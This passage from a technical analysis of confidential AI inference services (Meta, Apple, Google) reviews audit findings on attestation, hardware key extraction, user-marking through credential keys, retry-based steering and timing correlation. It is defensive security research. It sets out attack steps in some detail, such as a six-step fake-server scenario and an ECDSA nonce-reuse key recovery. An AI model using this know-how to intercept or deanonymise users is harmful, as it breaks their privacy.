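Hess and colleagues point out that keys extracted from compromised chips are freely available online, and that AMD still issues seven-year certificates for these chips. An insider would therefore not have needed to attack any hardware, which is probably why the auditors rated the difficulty of this attack as medium and that of the previous two as high.

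Malicious firmware can falsify both the chip identifier and the patch level in the report, so the phone has to read the chip's identity from AMD's certificate.

AMD offers another kind of signing key, the VLEK, which it issues to an operator instead of deriving it from a single chip. AMD keeps the private key and sends it in encrypted form to the operator's processors. Only Meta's machines would have Meta's key, but the auditors advised against using a VLEK because one physically compromised chip could leak the key for all of them. No one could then tell from the transparency log which chip was responsible.

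### A false server that phones would have accepted

These omissions would have let a small group of Meta engineers read users' messages without breaking into a production TEE. Hess and colleagues describe the parts of such an attack in separate scenarios, which fit together as follows:

1. An engineer buys an AMD server with old firmware and loads malicious firmware onto its security processor.
2. The firmware signs a false report. It contains the launch digest of Meta's genuine orchestrator, the latest patch level and the hash of a public key that the engineer generated.
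3. The engineer copies the report, the certificate and the private key to a computer inside Meta's network, along with Cloudflare's proof for the genuine image.
4. The engineers change the network configuration so that this computer sits between the gateway and the guests.
5. A phone connects and checks the report. AMD's signature is valid, the launch digest is in the log and the patch level looks current, so the phone sends its messages.
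6. The false server records the messages in plain text, passes them to the genuine service over a second connection and returns the answer.

The user would get a normal summary. Researchers watching the log would see nothing unusual, because the digest belonged to approved software. The engineers would need another weakness in the routing to send a chosen victim to the false server, but they could read any traffic that passed through it.

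Fixing any one of the three omissions would have stopped this version of the attack or made it harder, but what each fix achieves depends on what the attacker has stolen.

| What the attacker has | Nonce | Patch level from AMD's certificate | Check of the chip's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest's private key and an old report | Stops the attack | No effect if the chip was up to date | No effect if the chip was Meta's |
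| Malicious firmware on an unpatched chip | The chip has to sign a new report for each connection | Stops the attack | Stops the attack unless the chip is on Meta's list |
| A VCEK for the current patch level | No effect, because the attacker can sign new reports | No effect | Stops the attack unless the chip is on Meta's list |

If an attacker has stolen a VCEK for the current patch level, only checking the chip's identity helps. Meta had only partly implemented that check when Trail of Bits finished its review.

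### Protections that were optional

An SEV-SNP attestation report records many of the settings that an operator can turn on or off, and a phone can refuse to connect if those settings are too weak. Meta's app required only some of the protections that Hess and colleagues recommended.

| Setting | What it controls | Meta's app at the time of the audit | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEBUG | Debugging of the guest by the host | Required it off | Off |
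| MIGRATE_MA | Migration of the guest to another machine | Required it off | Off |
| SMT | Two threads sharing a processor core | Allowed it | Off |
| CIPHERTEXT_HIDING_DRAM | Hiding the guest's encrypted memory from the host | Did not check | On |
| RAPL_DIS | Switching off power readings that can act as a side channel | Did not check | On |
| MEM_AES_256_XTS | A longer key for memory encryption | Did not check | On |
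| CXL_ALLOW | Add-on devices that connect closely to the processor's memory | Did not check | Off |
| SINGLE_SOCKET | Keeping the guest on one processor | Did not check | On |
| ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE | Confirmation that the chip has looked for duplicate memory addresses | Did not check | Require it |

The auditors rated the omission as informational because these settings mostly make other attacks harder. In their example, an insider installs a CXL device, which can supply extra memory to a server, and uses it to restore an old copy of the memory page that holds the seed for the guest's random numbers. The guest then produces the same random numbers twice.

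This can be enough to reveal a private key. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates s from the message's hash h, the private key d and a secret random number k, where n is a public constant:

s = (h + r·d) / k  (mod n)

If the guest signs two different messages with the same k, both signatures have the same r. Anyone who sees them can subtract one equation from the other and solve for k, and then for the private key:

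k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)  (mod n)

d = (s₁·k − h₁) / r  (mod n)

Meta kept its requirements for DEBUG and MIGRATE_MA, and turned off SMT on its hosts through a platform setting. It told the auditors that its kernel did not support the remaining guest settings and that it was working with vendors to add support. The auditors also advised Meta to review AMD's specification after every firmware update, since new protections don't help a client that doesn't require them.

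### A GPU that nobody had checked

The phone relies on the guests to check the GPU that runs the language model. Meta's design called for the GPU machines to collect attestations from their GPUs and for the orchestrator to verify them. In practice, the guests neither generated nor verified any attestations. They switched on the GPU's confidential mode with NVIDIA's management tool without checking that it had worked.

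An insider could have exploited this with a malicious device that imitated an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The device would have recorded the user's messages and passed them to a real GPU running in normal mode. The phone's checks would have succeeded because the guest's processor and software were genuine.

Meta then added the comparison with NVIDIA's reference values described earlier, which also covers the switches that connect the GPUs. At the time of the fix review, those values were built into the guest image, and the guests did not yet check whether NVIDIA had revoked a certificate, though Meta planned to add that check. Hess and colleagues also suggested a transparency log for NVIDIA's reference values and certificates, which would let outsiders see which GPU firmware the guests accepted.

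### How attackers can extract keys

The voltage attacks on AMD's security processor are cheap and repeatable, and researchers have published them for the Rome and Milan generations. Since late 2024, other researchers have attacked the server's memory modules, which are easier to access than the security processor.

In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2024) exploited a small chip on each memory module that reports the module's size when the computer starts. They reprogrammed the chip with about $10 of equipment so that the module appeared larger than it was. The processor then used two addresses for the same piece of memory. AMD's hardware protected one address, but the host could reach the same data through the other. They used this access to replay a recorded launch digest, so a tampered guest received the attestation of a genuine one.

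AMD released firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at start-up. The ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE field in the attestation report shows that the chip has run this check, so a phone that ignores the field can't distinguish a protected machine from a vulnerable one.

De Meulemeester and colleagues defeated this repair in *Battering RAM* (2025). For about $50, they built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the memory module and the motherboard. The interposer behaves normally during start-up, so AMD's check passes, and then redirects addresses once the machine is running. A client can therefore receive a truthful confirmation that the check passed and still connect to a compromised machine.

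Other attacks only observe memory traffic. AMD and Intel encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An attacker who records these values while the processor signs something can spot repeats and work out k, the secret number in the ECDSA formula above. One signature is then enough to calculate the private key.

*WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) did this to obtain an attestation key from Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to DDR5, the newer memory that current servers use.

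| Attack | Equipment | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | A reprogrammed memory module, about $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | A tampered guest with a genuine-looking attestation |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 interposer, about $50 | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel SGX | False attestation on AMD, access to protected memory on Intel |
| WireTap | DDR4 interposer and second-hand measuring equipment, under $1,000 | Intel SGX | Intel attestation key |
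| TEE.fail | DDR5 interposer and measuring equipment, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, private keys from AMD guests |

*TEE.fail* extracted keys from an AMD guest even with ciphertext hiding on, because that setting blocks the host's software but not a probe on the memory bus. It also used stolen Intel keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without protection. Two months earlier, Hess and colleagues had written that SEV-SNP protected against attackers who passively read the memory. They had also advised Meta to accept only AMD's Genoa generation or later, because nobody had published a voltage attack on it. Following that advice still makes a VCEK harder to extract, but a newer processor no longer ensures that the guest's own keys are safe.

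AMD and Intel replied that physical attacks of this kind lie outside their threat models. AMD did release a firmware update for BadRAM, but neither company planned to fix the interposer attacks. Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a chip maker, since preventing them would probably require stronger memory encryption and new hardware. The exclusion is more of a problem for a confidential AI service, whose operator has the physical access these attacks require.

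If phones accept any genuine chip, an attacker can also buy a server and tamper with it at home, without access to the operator's machines. The attack is harder if phones accept only machines that the operator has identified and guarded, because the attacker then has to install an interposer in a data centre without anyone noticing.

### Linking an attestation to a known machine

#### Meta's published host identities

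Meta responded to TOB-WAPI-10 by recording each host's hardware identifiers when the host first joins the service, so it can detect later changes. It also publishes a digest of each VCEK certificate in a transparency log at Cloudflare. Meta considers this sufficient protection and says outsiders can now find out if the service uses a key publicly known to be compromised.

Hess and colleagues were less satisfied, because a chip's first registration doesn't prove where it came from or that nobody had tampered with it. An outsider can see the certificate in the log but can't tell whether the chip is in a Meta data centre or an engineer's garage. A key known to be stolen might attract attention, but the entry for a key that an insider had secretly extracted would look like any other.

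The log stops an attack only if the phone refuses servers whose chips are not in it. Otherwise, a researcher could find a false server only afterwards, by comparing the log with the reports that some users export.

The auditors proposed a stronger link, in which a certificate authority would issue a certificate to each approved host. The certificate would contain the identity of the host's processor, which the phone would compare with the identity in AMD's certificate. Meta would publish every host certificate in a log. Host certificates would expire after about 24 hours and session certificates after about an hour, so a stolen key would soon become useless.

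Certificates can only show which machines Meta has approved, so somebody also has to protect those machines. Hess and colleagues recommended the following measures:

- Meta keeps the servers in locked enclosures, and outside reviewers help inspect new hardware when it arrives.
- Security staff attach seals that show tampering, with serial numbers that only they know.
- The host keeps its certificate key in temporary memory, and a switch cuts the power if someone opens the enclosure. The host then loses the key and has to go through approval again.

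Meta said that a future design would include cryptographic attestation of the host, which it expected to resolve the finding fully.

#### Apple's ledger and two roots of trust

Apple has taken a stricter approach in Google's data centres, where it doesn't own the hardware. In its 2026 announcement, Apple says it keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet to reduce the risk of a supply-chain attack. Outsiders can verify the ledger cryptographically. InfoQ (2026) reports that the ledger tracks each physical component separately and does not rely on Google's attestation.

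In addition to the ledger, Apple requires attestation from two independent vendors. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google's Titan chip protects the host's startup process and that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host. According to Converge Digest, the attestation covers the host and the guest.

An attacker who steals an Intel attestation key using the *TEE.fail* method can set up a false server anywhere to deceive a client that trusts only Intel. Apple's design also requires a valid attestation from a second vendor and a machine that matches the hardware ledger. InfoQ concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone is not enough to break the chain of verification.

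This conclusion is right for a fake server elsewhere, but less certain for an attack on a genuine one. An interposer in an approved machine leaves the software unchanged, so both vendors' attestations could remain valid while the attacker records the encrypted memory. Operators therefore still need locks, seals and inspections, even with two roots of trust.

Outside auditors examine some of these physical procedures for Apple's own PCC. Apple publishes a quarterly report on how it sets up its PCC servers, verifies them and protects the information in them. The latest listed report covers the year to 30 April 2026, which ended before Apple announced PCC's expansion to Google Cloud. The auditors give no opinion on Apple's AI services themselves. Apple has promised to update the *PCC Security Guide* later in 2026 with more technical detail about the servers at Google.

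### When the operator checks the attestation

In the version of Private AI Compute that NCC Group audited in 2025, the phone relied on Borg Prime to check attestations. A server needs a token from Borg Prime before it can use Google's decryption key. Anderson and colleagues describe the same arrangement between Google's servers. Each server creates a key pair at start-up, proves its identity to Borg Prime and receives a signed token for its public key. Other servers check this token instead of the original attestation. Google calls this transitive trust, in which the phone trusts the first server, which trusts the next.

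Central checking has practical advantages. Google can raise the minimum patch level or exclude a compromised chip without updating any phones. An attacker with a stolen VCEK would have to get past Borg Prime's checks, which Google can supplement with its own records of its machines. Google manages Borg Prime and the key store under separate procedures, so one dishonest administrator should not be able to misuse them.

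However, the phone can't answer any of the questions in this section itself. Google as an organisation could have Borg Prime issue a token to a modified server that sent copies of user data elsewhere, and the phone would still encrypt its request to the same key. Anderson and colleagues note that only hiding users' IP addresses would then protect a particular person from being singled out.

#### An incomplete transcript

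The audit also found that Oak Session, the open-source protocol that connects the phone to Google's first server, did not record and verify a complete transcript of its messages. In a secure protocol, each side usually computes a hash of everything it has sent and received, and the connection fails if the two hashes differ. This prevents an attacker from changing an early message undetected. If the hash leaves out some messages, an attacker may be able to alter or replay them, or combine parts of different sessions.

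NCC Group warned that the omission could allow attacks on the protocol but did not determine whether anyone could exploit it. It rated the overall risk as low, and Google was designing a fix in November 2025.

The auditors also noticed a fragile function in the same library, which checks that each successful attestation belongs to the current session. If there are no successful attestations, the function still returns success. Other code should prevent this situation, so the auditors did not count it as a vulnerability, but they recommended that the function return an error instead. Meta's silent failure in checking models and prompts was a similar mistake, since in both cases the absence of a valid result did not stop the program.

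#### Google's move towards checks on the device

Google announced changes to Private AI Compute in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). According to Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), devices will be able to verify that the server software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data. Google has also published a record of its server software, an updated technical brief and the results of an independent audit. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025) lists a September 2026 audit of the memory system among its related reviews.

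Google Cloud already offers customers similar checks through software that lets an app verify a server's attestation while setting up an encrypted connection, so that only the verified server can read the user's prompt. Google is also extending confidential computing to its AI chips. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that the first confidential version uses AMD host processors. Any service that runs on it will therefore depend partly on AMD's attestation, and its clients will face the same questions about patch levels and stolen keys as Meta's clients.

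The planned memory feature makes these checks more important. Private AI Compute has so far erased a user's data after each task, so a false server could obtain only the requests that reached it. With the new feature, Google will keep an encrypted store of each user's context, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the model needs the stored context, the device will connect to a TEE, which will decrypt the data, answer the request and encrypt the data again. A device that accepted a false TEE could expose months of stored context along with the current request.

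## How can a request be steered to a chosen machine?

An attacker who controls one machine in a confidential AI service, through a kernel bug or a stolen chip key, may wait a long time for a particular person's messages. If the service has 2,000 machines and picks one at random for each session, each of that person's sessions has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching the attacker's machine. But if the attacker can recognise the person's requests before the service picks a machine, and can influence the choice, controlling one machine is as useful against that person as controlling all 2,000.

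### Apple's definition

Apple requires non-targetability, meaning that an attacker who compromises a few machines must not be able to steer specific users' requests to them. Apple contrasts this with an ordinary cloud service, where every application server holds credentials for the whole database. A break-in at any one of those servers exposes every user's data, including that of users with no open session on it.

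Apple calls its defence target diffusion. It begins with the metadata, the only part of a request that the load balancer can read. Apple leaves out anything that identifies the person or device and keeps only what the load balancer needs to find the right model. A third-party relay removes the IP address. The device also attaches a single-use token with an RSA blind signature, which is made without the signer seeing the value being signed.

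The signer has a public key (n, e) and a private exponent d. To get a signature on a token m, the device picks a random number r and sends m·rᵉ. The server raises this to the power d:

(m·rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ·r  (mod n)

The device divides by r, which leaves mᵈ, an ordinary signature on m. Because r was random, the server cannot match the number it signed to the token the device later presents.

The load balancer proposes the small set of machines to which the device encrypts its request. It receives nothing that identifies the user, so it cannot choose compromised machines for one particular person. An attacker who controlled both the load balancer and one machine could still include that machine in every user's set, but Apple says outsiders could detect this by auditing the selections statistically.

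Suppose there are 1,000 machines and the load balancer proposes them in sets of 10. Each machine should appear in about 1% of the sets, so one that appears in every set would stand out after a handful of requests. A more patient attacker might only double a machine's share to 2%. An auditor who collected 2,000 sets would then find that machine in about 40 of them instead of 20, a gap of about four and a half standard deviations. In practice the test is harder because Apple's load balancer favours machines that are likely to be ready, so selection is uneven even without an attack.

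### Apple's tokens under test

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), who are outside Apple, checked part of this design by reverse-engineering the software on a Mac and a research iPhone and monitoring what it sent. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, their paper at the security conference WiSec, reports that Apple's devices follow the published protocol, with some deviations in how the system handles tokens.

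The device uses two kinds of token. It first identifies itself to Apple and receives a long-lived token-granting token, one for each user and device. It presents this token through the relay to a separate service, which returns a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs both kinds blindly, so neither can be traced to the account. With each request, the device sends a one-time token for the gateway to check. It also encrypts the token-granting token together with the request, so that only the machine that processes the request can read it. Apple includes the token-granting token so that it can act against abuse in future.

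In the standard that Apple's tokens follow, each token contains a random number. Apple's one-time tokens contain a calculated one instead:

number in the one-time token = SHA-256( token-granting token ‖ salt )

Anyone who holds both tokens and the salt can confirm that the tokens belong together, and so can tell which requests came from the same device. Only the machine that processes the request receives all three. An attacker who broke into that machine could recognise a returning device, though not its owner. The gateway receives neither the salt nor the token-granting token, so this flaw doesn't help anyone steer requests.

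Dittmar and colleagues then altered the tokens stored on a device and sent requests with them.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Either kind of token, or both, taken from another Mac | Accepted |
| An expired one-time token with a later date in the device's own records | Refused |
| The same one-time token used again | Accepted two to five times, then refused |
| A token-granting token made up entirely of zeros | Refused |
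| Zeros in place of its type, random number and signature | Accepted |
| Zeros in place of its challenge or key identifier | Refused |

Two of these results contradict Apple's documentation and source code. The documentation says the system verifies that a one-time token came from the accompanying token-granting token, and the source code contains a signature check that seems to be inactive. These lapses weaken Apple's control over who uses the service more than they weaken anyone's anonymity. A normal device doesn't send the same one-time token twice, and the researchers had to restore a used one from a backup to do so. The missing signature check would become more serious if Apple began to block abusers by their token-granting tokens.

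Dittmar and colleagues reported in their conference talk that Apple clarified its documentation in response but left the protocol and the checks unchanged. They did not test how the load balancer selects machines, which is the part of target diffusion that matters most if an attacker already controls a machine.

### What each party on Meta's route can see

WhatsApp relies on a similar separation when it connects to Private Processing. According to Meta's white paper, the phone puts its TLS traffic for the CVM into a web request, adds its anonymous credential as a header, and encrypts the whole request with the public key of Meta's gateway. Setting up the TLS session takes several messages in each direction, so Meta uses a draft extension of OHTTP that carries them as chunks of one exchange.

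| Party | Does it know who is asking? | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's credential service | Yes, from the WhatsApp login | A blinded token |
| Fastly's relay | It knows the IP address | Nothing inside the request |
| Meta's gateway | No | The unblinded token and session headers |
| The CVM | No, unless the messages reveal it | The messages |

The gateway picks the machine, so an insider who wants to steer a request has to recognise the victim there. The gateway receives a token and an encrypted request, both of which depend on data Meta gave the phone earlier. In early 2025, an insider could have marked a user through either.

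### How Meta's token works

Meta's credential uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Multiplying a known point G by a secret number is easy, but recovering the secret number from the result is infeasible. Meta's server has a secret key sk and publishes the point Y = sk·G. Hess and colleagues give a simplified version of the protocol:

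1. The phone picks a random string x and converts it into a point on the curve, H(x).
2. It picks a random number r and sends the server the point B = H(x) + r·G.
3. The server multiplies the point by its secret key and returns S = sk·B.
4. The phone subtracts r·Y and keeps the result, T.
5. Later, through the relay, the phone sends x and a hash of x and T.
6. The server calculates sk·H(x) for itself, hashes it with x and accepts the token if the hashes match.

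The subtraction in step 4 works because the random part of the server's reply is a multiple of the public key:

S = sk·(H(x) + r·G) = sk·H(x) + r·Y

T = S − r·Y = sk·H(x)

The phone therefore ends up with a value that only the holder of sk could have produced, although the server never saw H(x).

This example uses small whole numbers in place of points and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let G = 5 and sk = 7, so Y = 35. Let H(x) = 20 and r = 9. The phone sends 20 + 9·5 = 65. The server calculates 7·65 = 455 and returns the remainder, 51. The phone calculates 9·35 = 315, which has a remainder of 12, and subtracts it to get 51 − 12 = 39. At redemption, the server calculates 7·20 = 140, which also has a remainder of 39, and accepts the token.

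The server cannot connect the 65 it saw at the start with the x it sees at the end. A phone with H(x) = 30 and r = 7 would also have sent 65, and for every other possible H(x) there is an r that gives the same number. (Real keys are far larger, since anyone could work out the 7 from 5 and 35.)

### Three ways to mark a user

The argument above depends on the server using the same key for everyone and multiplying correctly, and Meta's phones did not check either condition. The following table continues the example for an ordinary user and two victims whom an insider marks in different ways.

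| | Ordinary user | Victim with a separate key | Victim with a wrong reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key that the phone receives | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| Number that the phone sends | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Server's reply | 7·65 → 51 | 8·65 → 15 | 80, chosen arbitrarily |
| Phone's value of T | 39 | 59 | 68 |
| Does it match the usual key, 7? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it match the special key, 8? | No | Yes | No |

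#### A separate credential key

The phone got the credential service's public key from the service itself each time it asked for a new token, about every two days (TOB-WAPI-1). It could not tell whether other phones had received the same key. In a scenario Hess and colleagues describe, engineers write and approve a code change that gives one user a unique key. A second change makes the system try that key whenever a token arrives through the relay. If the key works, the request must have come from that user, and the system sends it to a compromised machine.

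The insider needs only one extra key to follow one person, but the service would need a different key for each user to identify everyone, and would have to search through those keys for every request.

#### A deliberately wrong reply

An insider could also target a victim without tampering with the keys, by returning a random point to the victim's phone instead of the correct result of the multiplication (TOB-WAPI-2). The phone could not check the result, so it would have stored an invalid token and used it later. The service would normally refuse such a token, but the insider could change the code to send any request carrying one to the compromised machine. The invalid token would identify the victim's request, and the victim would still get an answer as usual.

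This method is less precise, because a token can also fail for reasons unrelated to the attack, and some other users' requests might go to the same machine. This would matter little to an attacker looking for one person's messages.

#### A separate encryption key

The third method uses the gateway's public encryption key instead of the token (TOB-WAPI-3). Phones logged in to a Meta-controlled server once a day to fetch this key, so Meta could have given each user a different one. The gateway would then have recognised the sender of a request by which private key decrypted it, even though the relay had removed the IP address.

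The OHTTP standard already addresses this risk by requiring any service that uses it to guard against tracking through keys. Bakos Lang and colleagues found the same flaw independently and counted it among their three most notable findings.

Hess and colleagues rated all three flaws medium in both severity and difficulty. The transparency log would not have revealed them, because the credential service, the key server and the gateway are ordinary Meta servers outside the TEE. The victim's phone would have connected to a machine with an approved measurement, so the phone's checks would have passed.

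### Keys from a third party and a proof from the server

Meta fixed the flaws before launch. Phones now fetch both public keys from Fastly instead of Meta. Meta signs the package of keys, and the app contains the public key that verifies the signature, so Fastly cannot substitute its own keys. Meta can still create a special key for one person, but it would need Fastly to deliver that key only to that person's phone.

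The auditors had suggested that Meta either build the credential key into the app or derive new keys from a fixed one with each release. They advised against publishing frequently changing keys in a transparency log. An old key has to stay valid for a while after a new one appears, so an operator could withhold the new key from one phone and then recognise that phone by its use of the old one.

Fastly's involvement does not limit how often Meta changes the keys. If Meta issued new keys every few minutes, the key a phone used would show roughly when the phone fetched it, and few other phones might have the same key. Meta's paper describes key changes as a normal part of the service but gives no minimum interval between them.

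For the wrong replies, the server now sends a proof that it multiplied by the right key. In the usual form of such a proof, the server picks a random number k and calculates k·G and k·B. It then hashes these two points together with G, Y, B and S to get a number c, and calculates:

z = k − c·sk

It sends c and z to the phone. The phone doesn't know k or sk, but it can recover the two points from the values it has:

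z·G + c·Y = k·G

z·B + c·S = k·B

The phone hashes the results with the same four points and compares the hash with c. If the server returned something other than sk·B, the second equation gives the wrong point and the hashes differ. The server reveals nothing about its secret key, because the random k masks it. Both the iPhone and Android versions of WhatsApp now verify the proof and discard the token if the proof fails.

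This proof would not have been enough without the change in key distribution. It shows only that the reply matches the public key on the phone, so a victim with a separate key would have received a valid proof for that key. Hess and colleagues also advised Meta to check the other WhatsApp features that use the same credential system, such as the collection of usage data.

#### Tokens that serve more than one request

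A phone may use each of Meta's tokens for several requests, even simultaneous ones. The gateway can therefore tell that those requests came from the same phone, but not whose phone it is. If an insider identifies the sender of one request, perhaps by its timing, they also learn who sent the others with the same token. Apple intends each token for a single request, although its servers accepted some reused tokens in the WiSec tests.

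Google's system goes further, according to Anderson and colleagues. The phone uses one blind-signed token for the relay and another for its session with the server, and it starts a new session for every prompt, so Google should be unable to tell whether two prompts came from the same person. By reusing tokens, Meta avoids some of the traffic to the service that issues them. Meta told Trail of Bits that it was evaluating the risk of reuse.

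### How retries defeat random selection

Once the gateway can't recognise anyone, an attacker depends on chance. Suppose that 10 of a service's 1,000 machines are bad and that each attempt to connect reaches one at random. One attempt hits a bad machine 1% of the time. The chance of at least one hit in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − 10/1,000)ᵏ

An attacker who can't choose the machine may still be able to reject the service's choice. An insider on the network breaks the connection whenever the victim reaches an uncompromised machine, so the app tries again and the service picks another. If each attempt has a 1% chance of reaching a compromised machine, the chance of reaching one within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The user might mistake the retries for a slow connection.

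The insider can also shrink the pool, for example by taking machines out of service for maintenance. The table compares the full pool with a pool of 50 machines that still contains all 10 bad ones.

| Attempts | 10 bad machines in 1,000 | 10 bad machines in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Random selection therefore gives little protection without a limit on retries and a minimum pool size. With both, an attacker who wants a particular request has to compromise a large share of the machines, which is the broad attack that non-targetability is meant to force.

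Neither limit changes the risk over a long period of normal use. Someone who starts 100 sessions of their own accord also has a 63% chance of reaching a bad machine at least once. The attacker can't choose which session reaches it, and may not know whose request it is if it came through the relay. But the messages can reveal who the user is, particularly in a group chat where the request includes the senders' names.

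### Meta's direct connections

Meta now relies more on these limits. In its April 2025 description, Meta said the phone reaches the gateway through a relay that hides the phone's IP address from Meta and WhatsApp, and it mentioned no other route. Under the October 2026 design, some features bypass the relay once the gateway has picked a machine, so Meta may see the user's IP address.

The white paper does not list these features, but it says that a session can supply keys for real-time audio and video. Sending the audio and video through another company's servers would add delay, so speed is a plausible reason.

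In this arrangement, an insider can see which machine the victim's address is connected to but did not choose it. To get the victim onto a different machine, the insider has to force another selection. Meta counters this by choosing what it calls downstream connections at random, strictly limiting retries and setting a minimum pool size. Elsewhere in the paper, "downstream" seems to refer to the CVMs behind the one the phone reaches, such as those that run the models. If it means the same here, the orchestrator's random choice of a model server is part of the protection.

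These are the right measures, but Meta gives no figures for them. In the example above, with a limit of three attempts, the chance of a hit is 3% in the large pool and 49% in the small one. Readers of the white paper can't tell which figure is closer to that of Meta's system. A minimum pool size also doesn't limit how many of the machines in the pool are bad.

The paper also does not specify which software enforces the limits. If the app or the orchestrator enforces them, researchers can look for the rules in published code, and an insider cannot secretly relax them. The limits are only as reliable as Meta's internal controls if its ordinary routing servers enforce them.

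Even strict limits do not fully replace the relay, because the direct route exposes the user's IP address. An insider with 10 bad machines could wait while the victim used the service normally, then use the address to recognize any of the victim's sessions that reached one of those machines. Over 100 sessions, the insider would have a 63% chance of obtaining at least one without forcing any retries. The direct route still prevents an insider from picking a victim and reading their next request at will, but it offers less protection than the relay against a patient one. Meta could reduce the doubt about the direct route by publishing the limits and naming the features that use it.

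WhatsApp users can provide some evidence about how machines are selected. They can export transparency reports, which include the certificates for the processors that handled their requests, and each certificate belongs to a single chip. With enough reports, a researcher could count how often each chip appeared and check whether one person's requests reached the same few chips suspiciously often. The reports are off by default, so collecting enough of them would take some organisation.

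### If the relay and the operator work together

All these designs assume that the relay's owner and the operator of the AI service do not share information. If a Fastly employee told a Meta engineer when the victim's requests passed through the relay, the engineer could look for requests that reached the gateway at the same times. Fastly could also mark the victim's requests so that the gateway could divert them as they arrived. If the requests went to a compromised machine, the two employees could read the messages. Otherwise, they would learn only who was using the service and when.

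Neither the relay nor the servers behind it can target a user's requests alone. According to Meta, a relay that diverted one user's traffic to malicious machines would also need the gateway's private key, because the relay can't open the requests it carries. In Apple's service, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer requests by IP address.

In Meta's system, Fastly both runs the relay and distributes the keys. Hess and colleagues saw no new risk in this, since users already depended on Fastly not to collude. The arrangement doesn't increase the number of companies users must trust, but if Fastly were dishonest, it could help Meta either by revealing addresses or by delivering special keys, and no other company is in a position to notice.

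Meta's and Google's auditors both treated collusion as a limit of the design rather than a flaw the operator could fix. Hess and colleagues placed it outside their threat model. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that attacks on individual users are infeasible if Meta does not collude with a company such as Fastly or Cloudflare, and said users have to trust Meta not to do so.

Google's service, whose relays belong to Cloudflare and Fastly, has the same weakness. Anderson and colleagues recorded it as a formal finding with the lowest rating, informational, because they considered an attack unlikely. The relay company would break its contract with Google, an outside attacker would have to compromise both companies, and discovery would badly damage both companies' reputations. Google's technical controls would also still make it hard to get at the contents of a request.

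The first three reasons matter little if a court orders the companies to cooperate, which the auditors considered the most likely route. They thought Google's plan to let outsiders verify its server software would probably make even this cooperation detectable. In its published comments, Google promised that verification but did not address collusion separately.

The auditors' expectation holds for reading messages, because Google would have to run altered software and the attestation would show it, but not for identifying people. A relay can record addresses and times without any change to the server that runs the model, and no attestation in these systems covers the relay. An order to disclose only who sent a certain request could therefore leave no trace that a user's device could check.

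## Can timing, location and request size reveal who sent a request?

An operator may be able to identify the sender of a request without help from the relay company. Each phone contacts the operator once under its owner's account, to collect a credential, and again anonymously, to use it. The blind signature removes any mathematical link between the two contacts, but the operator's servers can still record when each one happened, and the operator may be able to link them if they happened close together.

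Suppose a phone logs in to the credential service at 03:12:07, and the gateway receives a request with a new token at 03:12:09. If no other phone has collected a token in the past few minutes, the request almost certainly came from that phone. The messages stay encrypted, but an insider can recognise the victim's token and route later requests that carry it to a compromised machine.

### Google's four-step handshake

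Anderson and colleagues found this weakness in the part of Google's system that hides users' IP addresses. Google told them that this type of design is inherently vulnerable to timing attacks in the worst case, such as when only one person is using the service.

A phone connects in four steps. The audit does not number them, but its description implies this order:

1. The phone contacts Google's issuance server, which returns a signed random number with a timestamp. The phone creates a fresh chain of certificates that includes this number.
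2. The phone sends the certificates and a blinded token to the issuance server, which signs the token.
3. The phone uses the token to connect through the relay to the inference server, which returns a random number for the session.
4. The phone returns to the issuance server for a second blind-signed token, based on the session's random number, and presents it to the inference server.

The phone presents its certificates to the issuance server but connects to the inference server anonymously. The time of each step limits when the others can have happened. If the inference server sends its random number at 12:00:00.2 and receives the second token at 12:00:00.9, the phone must have visited the issuance server between those times. An insider can rule out every phone that did not visit it then or had not completed the first two steps shortly before.

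Google's phones start a new session for each prompt, so every prompt requires a new visit to the issuance server. Each visit gives an insider another pair of times to match.

Unusual habits make it easier to match a person to their requests. Encryption doesn't hide a request's approximate size, so if someone regularly uploads long documents, an insider could link them over time to the large requests that arrive soon after their phone visits the issuance server. Someone who always sends two requests at once leaves a similar pattern. If a person sends a large request and then another, the gap between their visits to the issuance server may match the time the first request took to process. Anderson and colleagues noted that these methods work only against people whose behavior is predictably unusual, so an attacker can't rely on them to track a user of their choice.

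The auditors rated the overall risk as medium and the exploitability as low. An attacker needs a privileged position in Google's network and has to separate one person's traffic from many other requests, and the resulting correlations are weak. The auditors still called timing the most prominent risk to users' privacy in the system, because a lone insider could in principle carry out the attack and would be unlikely to get caught.

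Google replied that the risk was theoretical and that its many users add enough noise to make it hard to match queries to people. The auditors understood that Google was also developing a mitigation, but it is unclear whether Google has released it. The audit lists the finding as "reported", and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the web page that accompanies the audit, mentions no later fix.

### Meta's edge locations

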